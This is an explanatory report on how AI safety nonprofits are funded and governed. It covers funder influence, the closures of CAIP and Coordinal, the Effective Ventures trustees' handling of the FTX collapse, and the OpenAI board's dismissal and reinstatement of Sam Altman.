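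Unlike board members, who must act in the nonprofit's interests, funders also have purposes of their own. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth three days after publishing it, citing public statements that it called contrary to its values. It had every right to do so, but the decision will probably make other applicants more careful about what they say in public. In the same round, the company that runs SFF's process declined to take forward some applications that its evaluators had recommended. It now also consults nine outside organisations on contested grants, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. They have no veto, but their opinions of a nonprofit's work may reach the people who decide on its grant.

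Conflict-of-interest rules deal with part of this. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to declare close friends, partners, mentors and former employers among potential grantees, and can require them to withdraw from a case. It also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards. These rules cover the interests of individual employees and can't do much about a preference the whole institution shares, such as favoring research over campaigning.

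Withholding money is also a crude way to supervise a chief executive. A board can replace a poor chief executive and keep the organisation, whereas a funder that stops paying may lose both, unless it makes the next grant conditional on a change of leader. Funders often have more power than boards over whether a nonprofit survives, but they are badly placed to notice that its leader bullies staff or ignores the accounts. If the board has left such matters to the funder, they may go unchecked.

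### Two groups that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong laws on AI safety. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers, grew to ten staff and held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for money. CAIP needed at least $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left.

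Raising money had been easy the year before, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took 80 hours and raising that person's salary took one, and he hired accordingly. In 2025, funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and others all turned CAIP down, and by his account none offered a specific criticism of its work. They said that they had better options, that politics no longer looked promising, or that they had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. Any SFF grant would probably not arrive before September. CAIP closed later that year.

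Green-Lowe was asking for donations, so he had reason to present CAIP's record favourably. A former employee said that the organisation had hired too fast, put some people in the wrong jobs, and lost two early team members partly because of disagreements over direction. The same person also thought that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. CAIP's legal form made fundraising harder, because many foundations could not easily give to a 501(c)(4). All of this may be true, but CAIP never received a criticism that it could answer or act on while it still had money.

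Coordinal Research, a start-up that wanted to automate AI safety research, was legally a company but depended on much the same funders as the nonprofits. In 2025 it raised $125,000 from an investor, which after computing costs could pay two salaries in the San Francisco area for about six months at most. Talks with Coefficient began in December 2025, and the founder eventually proposed a $1 million budget. Coefficient declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience, but by then it was too late for Coordinal to act on that feedback.

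By the time Coefficient refused to fund the project, the founder had split from two successive co-founders, burned out, and decided to stop unless someone paid for the work. A test user had also failed to understand the product. The founder concluded from the earlier funding that a grant too small for the task may do harm, because it keeps people trying without giving them a real chance to succeed. CAIP, by contrast, had enough money to build a full team but later had none to keep it.

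### Money from the AI industry

Many people who have become rich from AI want to spend the money on making it safe, but people disagree about whether nonprofits should take that money. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

A nonprofit that hopes for a large gift from Anthropic's staff may soften a report on Anthropic without anyone asking it to. These donors may also prefer technical research, which their employers can use, to campaigns for laws that would slow their employers down. Much of their wealth is still in shares. An employee who plans to give away $10 million in stock will have only $5 million to give if a new law halves the share price, so a nonprofit that campaigns successfully for such a law could reduce its own future funding. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal suspected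 that funders' ties to AI companies had hurt CAIP, but was not confident of it.

But these donors often understand the risks better than other rich people do, and no one else is offering a comparable sum. A donor's stake in a company also does not always determine what they support. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic and still funded groups that want to slow AI development, including CAIP. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds that gifts from legitimately earned shares should be safer than grants from the crypto exchange FTX, some of which recipients had to return after it collapsed.

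Some funders have tried to stay independent of AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient does invest in AI companies, but said in October 2026 that by default it would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would not profit from companies affected by the policy work it funds. This removes a financial motive, but grantmakers are still connected to the companies through friendships and former jobs.

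The objection seems strongest for groups that test companies' models or campaign to restrict them, and weaker for groups such as training programmes. A donor who has sold the shares and given three years of funding in advance also has much less power over a nonprofit than one who gives annually and expects to be asked again. METR would face some of this problem even if it refused every such gift, because companies give it free access to their models.

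## What should a board do, and who sits on one?

Funders see little of how a chief executive runs an organisation day to day, so spotting trouble falls mainly to the board. People with long experience of these boards disagree about how much a board should do.

### Power without time or information

Holden Karnofsky describes the problem at length in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on four other boards when he wrote the essay.

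The argument starts from the premise that in a well-run organisation, each task has one person with the power to make decisions, enough time to follow the work, clear responsibility for the result, and something to lose if it goes badly. A company's chief executive meets all four conditions, but a nonprofit's board has only the power to make decisions.

A majority of board members can vote to dismiss the chief executive, remove another member or close the organisation. Only the board can remove a member who does the job badly. But members meet only every few months and often know almost nothing about the organisation they control. They rarely have clear individual responsibilities, so each can assume that somebody else is checking the accounts or talking to staff. They may not even agree on what they are responsible for as a group. A company's directors know that they are supposed to increase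 its value, while a nonprofit's directors have only a mission statement, which is often vague.

In Karnofsky's experience, most boards in this position either question everything and end up micromanaging the chief executive, or approve whatever the chief executive suggests, including new board members.

Board members are usually right to defer to the chief executive, because a member who has spent two days on the organisation this year will be wrong more often than a competent leader who has spent two hundred. But a member who always defers gets no practice at disagreeing and has no independent information on the rare occasion when the chief executive is the problem.

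Karnofsky deliberately gives no real examples, so the essay is one experienced person's impression rather than a study. Still, it seems to describe a common situation, since people from more than one organisation read a draft and thought it was about theirs. The claim that nobody can hold a board to account is slightly too strong, because regulators, main funders and, at some nonprofits, voting members have some power to do so. But outsiders are unlikely to notice a board that is merely inattentive.

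### A short list of duties

Karnofsky's remedy is for the board to do a few things thoroughly and otherwise stay out of the way. Its most important duty is to judge the chief executive's performance. It should also choose and review its own members, guard against agreements that would reduce its powers, and watch for risks of damage that a future chief executive could not undo. The board can replace a chief executive who wastes some money with a better one, but bankruptcy would leave no organisation for a successor to run.

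Karnofsky suggests spending about an hour of a full board meeting each year on risks of this kind, and gives rough thresholds for what deserves attention:

| Subject | Serious enough for the board | Usually not |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A decision that raises the chance of collapse by at least 10 percentage points | Questionable spending, or a runway slightly shorter than at similar groups |
| Accounts | An auditor's warning about financial controls, or no audit at all | Most other accounting matters |
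| Reputation | The lack of a crisis plan at a group exposed to bad publicity | A decision that might attract a critical article |
| Assets | A transfer of about a third or more to a body the board does not control | A new affiliate that mainly takes donations abroad |
| Staff | Doubling or halving the workforce | Smaller hirings and dismissals |

AI safety nonprofits often cross some of these thresholds. FAR.AI planned to double its technical staff, and the Center for AI Policy more than doubled in size before it closed. A grant that pays for such growth is therefore a matter for the board, even if everyone sees it as good news.

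American tax data republished by the website Civic Intelligence show two less clear cases at Redwood Research in 2024. Redwood handed Constellation, the shared office it ran in Berkeley, to a new nonprofit, along with a $250,000 grant and building improvements worth $429,955. The grant and improvements came to about 8% of Redwood's net assets at the start of the year, far below a third, but Redwood was also giving up a whole programme. Redwood also had no independent audit that year. An audit may have seemed poor value for an organisation with six employees and an income of only $22,060, but Redwood still held $6.5 million in net assets.

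Karnofsky borrows a traffic-light scheme for judging the chief executive from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Green means the chief executive decides and board members only advise. Red means the board has decided to replace the chief executive. Yellow means members have doubts, and inexperienced boards tend to stay there indefinitely, which leaves the chief executive unable to lead. Hoffman advises the whole board to agree that the light is yellow, on what would change it, and on how long the board will take to decide.

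For a year-old group with three employees, Karnofsky thinks two or three people whom the founder trusts are enough, because the worst likely outcome is wasting a small budget. Ideally, the founder trusts them to dismiss the founder if necessary, not merely to be loyal. Groups can outgrow this arrangement quickly. An evaluator with a dozen staff may handle an AI company's confidential information and publish findings that governments use, so a careless leader could do far more harm than wasting the budget.

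### Should the board help to set strategy?

BoardSource takes the broader view that boards should determine the organisation's mission, help set its long-term direction and oversee its finances in some depth.

The narrow view is incomplete because a board can't judge a chief executive until it has decided what doing well would mean. Karnofsky recognises this and gives the example of a charity that exists to help animals everywhere. One board member may want to help as many animals as possible, which probably means farm animals, while another wants to keep helping the animals the charity has always helped. They could judge the same chief executive in opposite ways. Likewise, two people who both want to reduce the dangers of AI may disagree about whether to help AI companies test their models or to campaign for laws that would stop some of those models from being built.

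The main argument against having a board set strategy is that it lacks the time and knowledge. Beth Barnes of METR found it hard to set priorities even two months ahead, so a board that meets four times a year could hardly choose which models METR should test. It could still decide whether METR should ever accept money from AI companies, or whether routine auditing is part of its mission. Those decisions should last for years and don't require keeping up with the latest releases.

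A reasonable compromise is for the board and chief executive to agree on written goals for the next year or two, and for the chief executive to choose how to meet them. The goals have to be specific enough for the board to tell whether they were met. "Reduce the risk from advanced AI" is too vague, but "persuade two AI companies to adopt a particular test by next December" would work.

Karnofsky disagrees with founders who want a board mainly for advice, contacts and prestige. He says that a nonprofit can hire experts to advise it without giving them a vote, and that celebrities often have little time for the work and no wish to cause conflict. Founders can reasonably worry that a board member might use the vote to replace a good leader for bad reasons. But a founder who chooses members mainly to avoid that risk will probably end up with people who would never dismiss anyone.

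### No agreed list of reforms

As part of a project on reforms in effective altruism, Julia Wise and Ozzie Gooen asked people what boards should change. These included board members of small and larger organisations, inside and outside the movement, and staff who worked closely with boards. Wise and Gooen found no consensus on obvious reforms that organisations should prioritise.

They also left open when a board should follow standard practice or try something different, whose version of standard practice to trust, and how to weigh professional skills such as law and finance against commitment to the mission. Wise and Gooen suspected that organisations spent too little time recruiting board members, but accepted that hiring an employee deserves more time.

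They were more definite about time, suggesting that a member give at least two hours a month once an organisation has about five full-time staff, and possibly far more in a crisis. Some boards report more than this on their tax returns. Redwood listed two hours a week for its unpaid directors in 2024, and MIRI listed one. Organisations estimate these hours themselves, and the round figures suggest they are rough. They also don't show whether members used the time to learn anything the chief executive had not told them.

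### The working tools

Most of the usual tools help boards get information or make it easier for members to disagree. Experienced people recommend them for sensible reasons, but neither Karnofsky nor Wise and Gooen have data showing that boards using them perform better.

A board's most basic task is to review the chief executive every year. In the version Karnofsky has seen most often, one board member interviews the chief executive's direct reports, considers what the organisation has achieved, and writes a report on what the chief executive does well and could do better. Staff often hold back, even if the interviewer promises anonymity. At a group the size of Redwood in 2024, the chief executive could probably guess who said what. Interviewing former employees as well would help, because they have less to lose.

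Board members can also learn from junior staff, who may see the organisation differently from senior managers. Wise and Gooen suggest interviews, office hours with board members, and visits to staff events. Karnofsky likes the idea of a staff liaison, a board member who talks to employees often and in confidence. The liaison needs some restraint, because managers will lose the authority to settle ordinary disagreements if employees start taking them to the board. It is worth agreeing in advance which complaints the liaison will take further.

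Closed sessions let board members talk frankly without the chief executive and staff. If the chair asks whether anyone wants one, saying yes is awkward because it suggests a complaint. Karnofsky recommends putting a closed session on the agenda and holding it whether or not anyone asks.

Recusal works less well on a small board. Redwood's conflict-of-interest rule, as reproduced by Civic Intelligence, requires full disclosure and approval by a majority of the directors who have no interest in the matter. When one of Redwood's three directors withdraws, both of the others must approve the decision. If a second director had a conflict, the third would decide alone. A board of six to eight people can lose two members to conflicts or illness and still have a proper discussion.

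Fixed terms make it easier to part with a board member who has lost interest. Without them, someone has to raise the subject, and friends may never do so. When a term ends, Wise and Gooen want the member and the rest of the board to ask whether the arrangement still makes sense, rather than have the member leave automatically. Someone who suited a start-up may be wrong for an organisation ten times the size.

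Wise and Gooen recommend making one employee responsible for board administration. They got quite different estimates of the work from two organisations of similar size, both with roughly 40 staff or more. One estimated 20 hours a month and the other about six. The lower figure included 20 hours of preparation for each meeting but left out the budget. This employee normally works for the chief executive, so the board papers will tend to reflect what the chief executive wants to discuss. The chair should therefore help to set the agenda. If the chair is an employee, Karnofsky would give this role to a board member who is not on the staff.

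One staff member whom Wise and Gooen consulted recommended settling in advance which decisions the chief executive can make alone, which need the board's advice and which need a vote. Another option is for the chief executive to announce a plan and go ahead unless a board member objects by a certain date. This suits busy boards, but silence may only mean that nobody read the plan, so this method is a poor way to approve anything on Karnofsky's list of serious matters.

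Wise and Gooen also think boards should have directors' and officers' insurance. It covers legal claims against board members and senior staff over decisions they made for the organisation, such as a former employee's claim of unfair dismissal. Many nonprofits promise in their bylaws to pay such costs themselves, but they can't keep that promise if they run out of money. Without insurance, members may be tempted to resign just when the organisation most needs a functioning board.

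### Who sits on the boards

The boards on record are very different. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists five voting members at the end of 2024 and counts three as independent. The other two were almost certainly MIRI's head researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, who both had the title of director on the 2022 return. ProPublica lists Adam Gleave as an unpaid director of METR in 2024, and METR's *Emma Abele* describes its former chief executive as an adviser and board member who has been on leave since February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists five board members.

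Two organisations outside AI safety are useful for comparison. Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology, lists six board members in *Our People*. The Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with researchers and campaign groups, has a much larger board, listed in *Our Team*.

In the table, "staff" means people who work for the organisation, including its chief executive and anyone on leave. "Funders" means large donors to AI safety work and employees of grantmakers. The last column gives jobs and board seats elsewhere in AI, with a year if the tie may have ended. "None found" means only that no such tie appears in these records. The information on ENAIS comes from its 2025 job advert.

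| Organisation | Members | Staff | Funders | Ties to other AI organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (2024) | 5 | 2: Yudkowsky and Soares | None found | Soares: Center for AI Policy board (2023) |
| Redwood Research (end of 2024) | 3 | 1: Shlegeris | None found | None found |
| METR | At least 2 | Abele, on leave | None found | Gleave: chief executive of FAR.AI |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | At least 1: Aguirre | Tallinn | Krakovna: Google DeepMind (2024) |
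| ENAIS (2025) | 6 | 2 worked on its main course programme | Not known | Not known |
| Data & Society | 6 | None | None found | Venkatasubramanian: Partnership on AI board |
| Partnership on AI | At least 17 | None found | McGlinchey, of the Ford Foundation | At least 6 work for large AI or technology companies |

The boards of the AI safety groups consist largely of insiders, though not always current employees. All five members of the Future of Life Institute's board helped to found it, so dismissing Anthony Aguirre would mean dismissing a fellow founder. Redwood officially counts two of its three directors as independent. One of the two is the chair, Nathaniel Thomas, its former chief executive, whom Redwood and a related organisation paid about $274,000 in 2023. At most one of the three would count as independent under a test that excluded anyone with close ties to the organisation or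 its chief executive.

Wise and Gooen weakly advise against board arrangements like MIRI's. They accept that a chief executive may sit on the board, perhaps without a vote, but dislike giving votes to other employees, who would then help supervise their own boss. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appears to have no seat, but two employees, Yudkowsky and Soares, have votes. If Bourgon gave either of them a poor review, that person could vote on Bourgon's future at MIRI. The three outside members can outvote the two employees only if all three agree.

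### People with several roles

Boards overlapped more closely a few years ago. In 2022 Paul Christiano was president of the Alignment Research Center, the research nonprofit from which METR later separated, and Karnofsky was its secretary and treasurer. Both were also directors of Redwood, according to the centre's return for that year, republished by Civic Intelligence. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had granted Redwood more than $9.4 million by July 2022. Christiano and Karnofsky left Redwood's board in 2023, according to ProPublica. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, left the board in August 2024.

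Civic Intelligence's *NATE SOARES* lists Soares as a board member of the Center for AI Policy, but the page matches people by name alone, so the board member could be someone else with the same name. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, sits on the board of the London Initiative for Safe AI, distributes money through Manifund and advises three other organisations.

Wise and Gooen describe what can go wrong when one person has several roles. Others may hesitate to criticise someone who could affect their next job or grant. A scandal involving that person can damage every organisation they help to run. A scandal at one organisation can also force its people to withdraw from decisions at the others, as happened at Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. The person must also remember which confidential information belongs to which organisation.

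Gleave's seat on METR's board shows the benefit and the risk of appointing a fellow chief executive. A fellow chief executive can tell whether a hiring plan is realistic and will recognise a vague answer about money. But FAR.AI and METR may also want the same researchers or grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund consults FAR.AI, among others, about contested applications, so Gleave should stay out of that process if METR comes up.

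Writers disagree more sharply about having funders on boards. Karnofsky thinks a major funder can make a good board member, because they care about the results and are in a position to challenge the chief executive. This description also fit Karnofsky himself. Wise and Gooen point out that staff and other board members may hide problems when a funder is present, and suggest that the others sometimes meet or correspond without the funder. They also see a benefit, since a funder on the board can hear legally privileged information that the nonprofit could not otherwise share.

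They see reliance on one funder, though, as a bigger risk than a board seat for that funder's employee. Open Philanthropy could have forced out a grantee's leader by threatening to stop its funding, even without anyone on the board. This seems right about power, but a seat still gives the funder information about the organisation. A board whose members all depend on the funder's goodwill also has less reason to question the funder's plans for the organisation. Coefficient now generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, which frees a seat for somebody else but leaves its financial power intact.

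### Knowledge of the field or distance from it

People who know AI safety well can judge whether a research programme is good, but they are also likely to have worked with the chief executive or to hope for a grant from the same funder. A retired finance director from another field has none of these ties and will probably read the accounts more carefully, but could hear a year of presentations without noticing that the research was failing.

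The Partnership on AI has an expert board that includes people from Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. That may suit an organisation whose purpose is to bring companies and their critics together, but it would be a bad board for METR, which has to publish unwelcome findings about some of the same companies. The board also has more than ten members, and Karnofsky regards ten as the practical maximum unless a smaller committee does most of the work.

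Data & Society's executive director, Janet Haven, does not sit on its board, and nor does anyone else on its staff list, which is closer to what a sceptic of insider boards would want. Suresh Venkatasubramanian sits on both this board and the Partnership on AI's, so overlapping board membership is not unique to AI safety.

Independence from the chief executive seems to matter more than technical knowledge in a board's most important decision, whether to replace the chief executive. Karnofsky proposes a similar test, that a good board member will get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would serve the mission. A board can pay two outside researchers to assess the organisation's work and report in a closed session, but it can't do much about a member who understands the research well and would never vote against an old friend.

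An independent board still needs members who understand the field. Without them, the others will depend on the chief executive to explain what the outside assessment means, and they may panic over a research setback that wouldn't worry an expert. A board of six could have two people with technical knowledge, one with experience of finance or law, and one who has managed a larger organisation. Most members should neither work for the chief executive nor expect to need a favour from the same people, which matters more than the exact mix.

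### Open recruitment

Most founders start by asking people they know to join the board, and an established board can easily keep recruiting the same way. This is quick and brings in members whom others already trust, but those members also tend to know one another, hold similar opinions and owe their seats to the person they are supposed to supervise.

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, One for the World and Effective Ventures, three organisations connected with effective altruism, tried advertising for board members. One for the World, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, reported more than 20 applicants who would have made valuable board members. Some were so impressive that it would never have approached them, assuming they'd say no.

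Wise and Gooen heard a less encouraging account from organisations, which told them that suitable, willing candidates were hard to find and that people with weaker ties to effective altruism were less inclined to give their time to organisations serving that community. Both accounts can be true, because plenty of professionals can understand a charity that raises money to fight poverty, but fewer will volunteer to supervise research on whether AI models deceive their users. An organisation that has asked only its friends to join its board doesn't know how many other people would be willing.

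The main objection is that board members have legal power, and it is hard to tell from an application how someone will use it. Someone may apply for the prestige or misunderstand the mission, and removing a bad board member is unpleasant. Interviews can reduce the risk if the questions are direct. A candidate should be able to explain what they would do about a chief executive who was popular with staff but achieving little. Karnofsky has asked prospective members questions like this and found that most had not thought about them. The board can also invite a candidate to observe a meeting before either side commits.

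Advertising board seats does not guarantee independence, however. If the chief executive writes the advert, reads the applications and picks the finalists, the new members may be as reluctant to disagree with the chief executive as the old ones. Board members who are not on the staff should run the search, and should ask for the chief executive's opinion without granting a veto.

Some good candidates can't spare the time for unpaid board work. Rethink Priorities began paying its board members for this reason. Paying them is legal in the US but unusual, and British charities generally cannot do it. Payment may widen the pool of candidates, but a member who relies on the fee has a reason not to upset colleagues who vote on reappointment.

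An organisation also needs a vacant board seat before it can advertise one. MIRI's three outside members, Edwin Evans, Anna Salamon and Blake Borgeson, appear on every annual return from 2018 to 2024 in ProPublica's records, so MIRI had no empty outside seat in that time that would have forced it to consider anyone else. Evans has been on the board since at least 2014 and was chair until Yudkowsky took over in 2023. The three may well be the right people, and a decade of experience is valuable on a board that meets only occasionally.

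## What happened when boards faced a crisis?

A board can get by for years on a few meetings and the chief executive's reports, until there is a crisis. In November 2022, one of the donors to Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several AI safety groups, went bankrupt. Tasha McCauley, who sat on the Effective Ventures board, was also on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI when that board dismissed the company's chief executive a year later and had to accept his return within five days.

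Neither organisation is a typical AI safety nonprofit. Effective Ventures was an effective altruism body, and OpenAI builds advanced AI and is far richer than the groups that study AI's dangers. But there is no comparable public record of a board crisis at a small research group.

### A dozen projects and no chief executive

Effective Ventures was two legally separate charities, one British and one American, which together acted as fiscal sponsor to about a dozen projects. These included 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, Longview Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy. As sponsored projects, none of them was a separate legal entity.

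Neither charity had a chief executive. According to *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (Cotton-Barratt and Kagan, 2023), the head of each project reported directly to a board of volunteers. The British board had five trustees and the American one had three. Nick Beckstead sat on both, so seven people supervised all the projects, which had a combined budget of more than $100 million. The trustees spent more time on this than board members usually do, but each project still got less attention than an ordinary board of its own would have given it.

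Administration had not kept up with this growth. In mid-2022 the British side had one in-house lawyer, who had just started, and the American side had no full-time equivalent. That year some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX, had promised but not yet paid, so in effect they were using general funds that nobody had assigned to them. The trustees had begun to discuss reforms but carried out few before the crisis.

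### The first months after FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another trustee, Will MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. Both withdrew from all discussions and decisions about FTX. Withdrawing was clearly right, but it left three people on the British board and only two on the American one to handle the matter.

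The British charity reported a serious incident to the Charity Commission eight days after FTX's bankruptcy. The charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies, which the trustees set aside. They also obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency. This clearance protects an organisation from a money-laundering charge if money it handles turns out to be criminal. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December.

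Meanwhile, the boards looked for people to run the charities full time. In mid-November Howie Lempel took leave as chief executive of 80,000 Hours to become interim chief executive of the British charity, so 80,000 Hours needed an interim leader too. Zachary Robinson, formerly chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, took over the American charity on 30 January 2023. The project heads kept control of their own projects and still reported mainly to the boards. The interim chief executives handled legal, financial and other problems that affected a whole charity, which cut the number of main decision-makers on those matters from seven to two.

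The boards did not announce Lempel's appointment until Robinson started, about eleven weeks later. They apologised and said they had been wrong to put so little effort into being open. Even with chief executives in place, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. In nine weeks they spent more time in meetings than the average board in the BoardSource survey did in a year.

Lawyers strongly advised the charities to say little in public, because anything staff wrote might help the lawyers recovering money for FTX's creditors. At first, staff and trustees needed central approval for any public comment on FTX. This rule applied both to projects that had no wish to discuss FTX and to those, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose supporters badly wanted an explanation. The boards loosened the rule considerably in February 2023.

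The charities' leaders later concluded that the policy had been too strict and had lost them trust, but they were unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake. It may have prevented lawsuits, though nobody can know how many. They were more confident that they should have learned earlier how legal privilege works (the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court). The British and American rules differ, and staff had to work out the differences during the crisis, with expensive outside lawyers.

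### What the investigators found

Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud for which a court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Effective Ventures published little beyond that conclusion, because it did not want to expose confidential sources or give up legal privilege.

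The Charity Commission instead examined whether the British trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had governed it. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published on 22 May, was favourable about their response to the crisis but less favourable about the years before it. The table compares the regulator's findings with statements by the charities' leaders.

| Subject | What the Charity Commission found | What Effective Ventures' leaders say |
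|---|---|---|
| Response to the collapse | Trustees acted diligently and quickly, and took independent legal advice | They were constantly short of staff and should have hired more people, even in the middle of the crisis |
| Conflicts of interest | No evidence of an unmanaged conflict over FTX money, but no formal training, and no duty to declare potential conflicts on joining the board until October 2022 | Trustees had not been in the habit of prompting one another to withdraw |
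| Money | The charity had financial policies but did not follow or regularly review them as it grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022 | Some projects spent promised money before it arrived |
| Safeguarding | One serious, isolated incident involving a trustee before he joined the board; revised policies still needed some work | They updated the policies, which could still be clearer |

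Public statements were more flattering. Effective Ventures Foundation (2024) emphasised that it had taken "expected and appropriate steps" and that the Commission had found no unmanaged conflicts. This was accurate, but the Commission had also found that the two trustees' FTX roles made it unclear at any given time whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The lack of a formal process had exposed the charity to risk, although no harm resulted. Amy Spiller, the Charity Commission's head of investigations, described the charity as "on a surer footing" for the future.

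The leaders also say they made all the changes mentioned in the Commission's report on their own initiative, not because of its recommendations. They seem largely right about the timing. In early 2023, for example, the British charity adopted a written scheme setting out which decisions the trustees had delegated and to whom. But in January 2024 the Commission used its formal power to give advice, and it still wanted stronger safeguarding policies after the charity had revised them. An open inquiry also gives trustees a good reason to reform before the regulator asks them to.

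Neither investigation settled whether leaders should have been warier of Bankman-Fried. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the American board in 2023, said that some people in effective altruism had ignored warning signs about him, and called for an external investigation with published results. Robinson opposed one. Mintz's investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, and people with sensitive information would probably want confidentiality, which would make it hard to publish anything convincing. These obstacles would not have prevented a narrower review of what the trustees knew about a major donor and what they did about it.

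### Repayment, new boards and closure

In December 2023 the charities announced that they had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, which leaves about $22.5 million paid by the American one. The money was either FTX's own or money that other donors had agreed could go towards the settlement, and none of it came from new donations.

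By 2024 all seven trustees from before the crisis had left or were about to leave. One British trustee resigned over the safeguarding incident. Kagan left over disagreements with the boards and effective altruism leaders about their conduct before and after FTX's collapse. Beckstead stepped down in August 2023 because his recusal left him with too little useful work, according to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*. MacAskill had been waiting for replacements, but recruitment was slow and he was still missing much of the board's business, so he left that September, according to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*. McCauley, Claire Zabel and Nicole Ross followed.

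The boards struggled to find new trustees for unpaid, stressful jobs at charities that were closing, and a search for a new American chief executive failed. They put more weight than before on experience of running organisations. They checked candidates' references and social media, and let project heads raise concerns about the finalists. One new British trustee, Patrick Gruban, had publicly criticised the boards the year before.

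The turnover removed the ties to FTX but left close ties to the largest remaining donor, Open Philanthropy, and not all the new trustees were independent of management. Robinson joined the American board while he was the organization's chief executive, and Anna Weldon, Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations, joined later. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) shows that Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) still depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding.

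The British trustees decided in November 2023 to turn every project into an independent organisation and take on no new ones. Most projects already wanted to leave. While they shared a charity, a lawsuit or scandal involving one project could hurt all the others, and each had to follow policies written for projects with very different needs. Independent projects could also have boards that gave them more attention.

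Closing took longer than planned. The leaders had expected the separations to take one or two years. GovAI left on 15 November 2024 and 80,000 Hours on 31 March 2025, but the Centre for Effective Altruism had still not left by June 2025. The British charity also had to sell Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford bought in 2022 to host events. The house sold for £5.95 million in November 2025, after the charity wrote £8.6 million off its value, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). By then the trustees expected to wind the charity up "in 2026 or beyond".

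The closure was fairly successful. The charities repaid the money, and the established projects that left could keep their staff and continue their work under their own boards. But the reforms would have been easier before the bankruptcy, when the trustees could already have noticed that a dozen managers were reporting to a committee.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money for computing, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control and investors could not vote on its members. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Three other members had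 left earlier that year without being replaced, so four votes were now enough to dismiss the chief executive.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a short announcement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this hindered its work, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the public. Brockman resigned that evening.

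Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. When talks failed on Sunday night, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted doing so.

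Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive but gave up his board seat for the time being and accepted an outside review. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

### What came out later

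The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning the main people affected or giving Altman a chance to respond.

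Toner gave a more damaging account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied to it. By her account, the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he considered unfair to OpenAI. In an essay for *The Economist* the same month, Toner and McCauley argued that the episode showed that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor replied that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns led to the dismissal. Altman has said that he should have handled a disagreement with a board member more gracefully.

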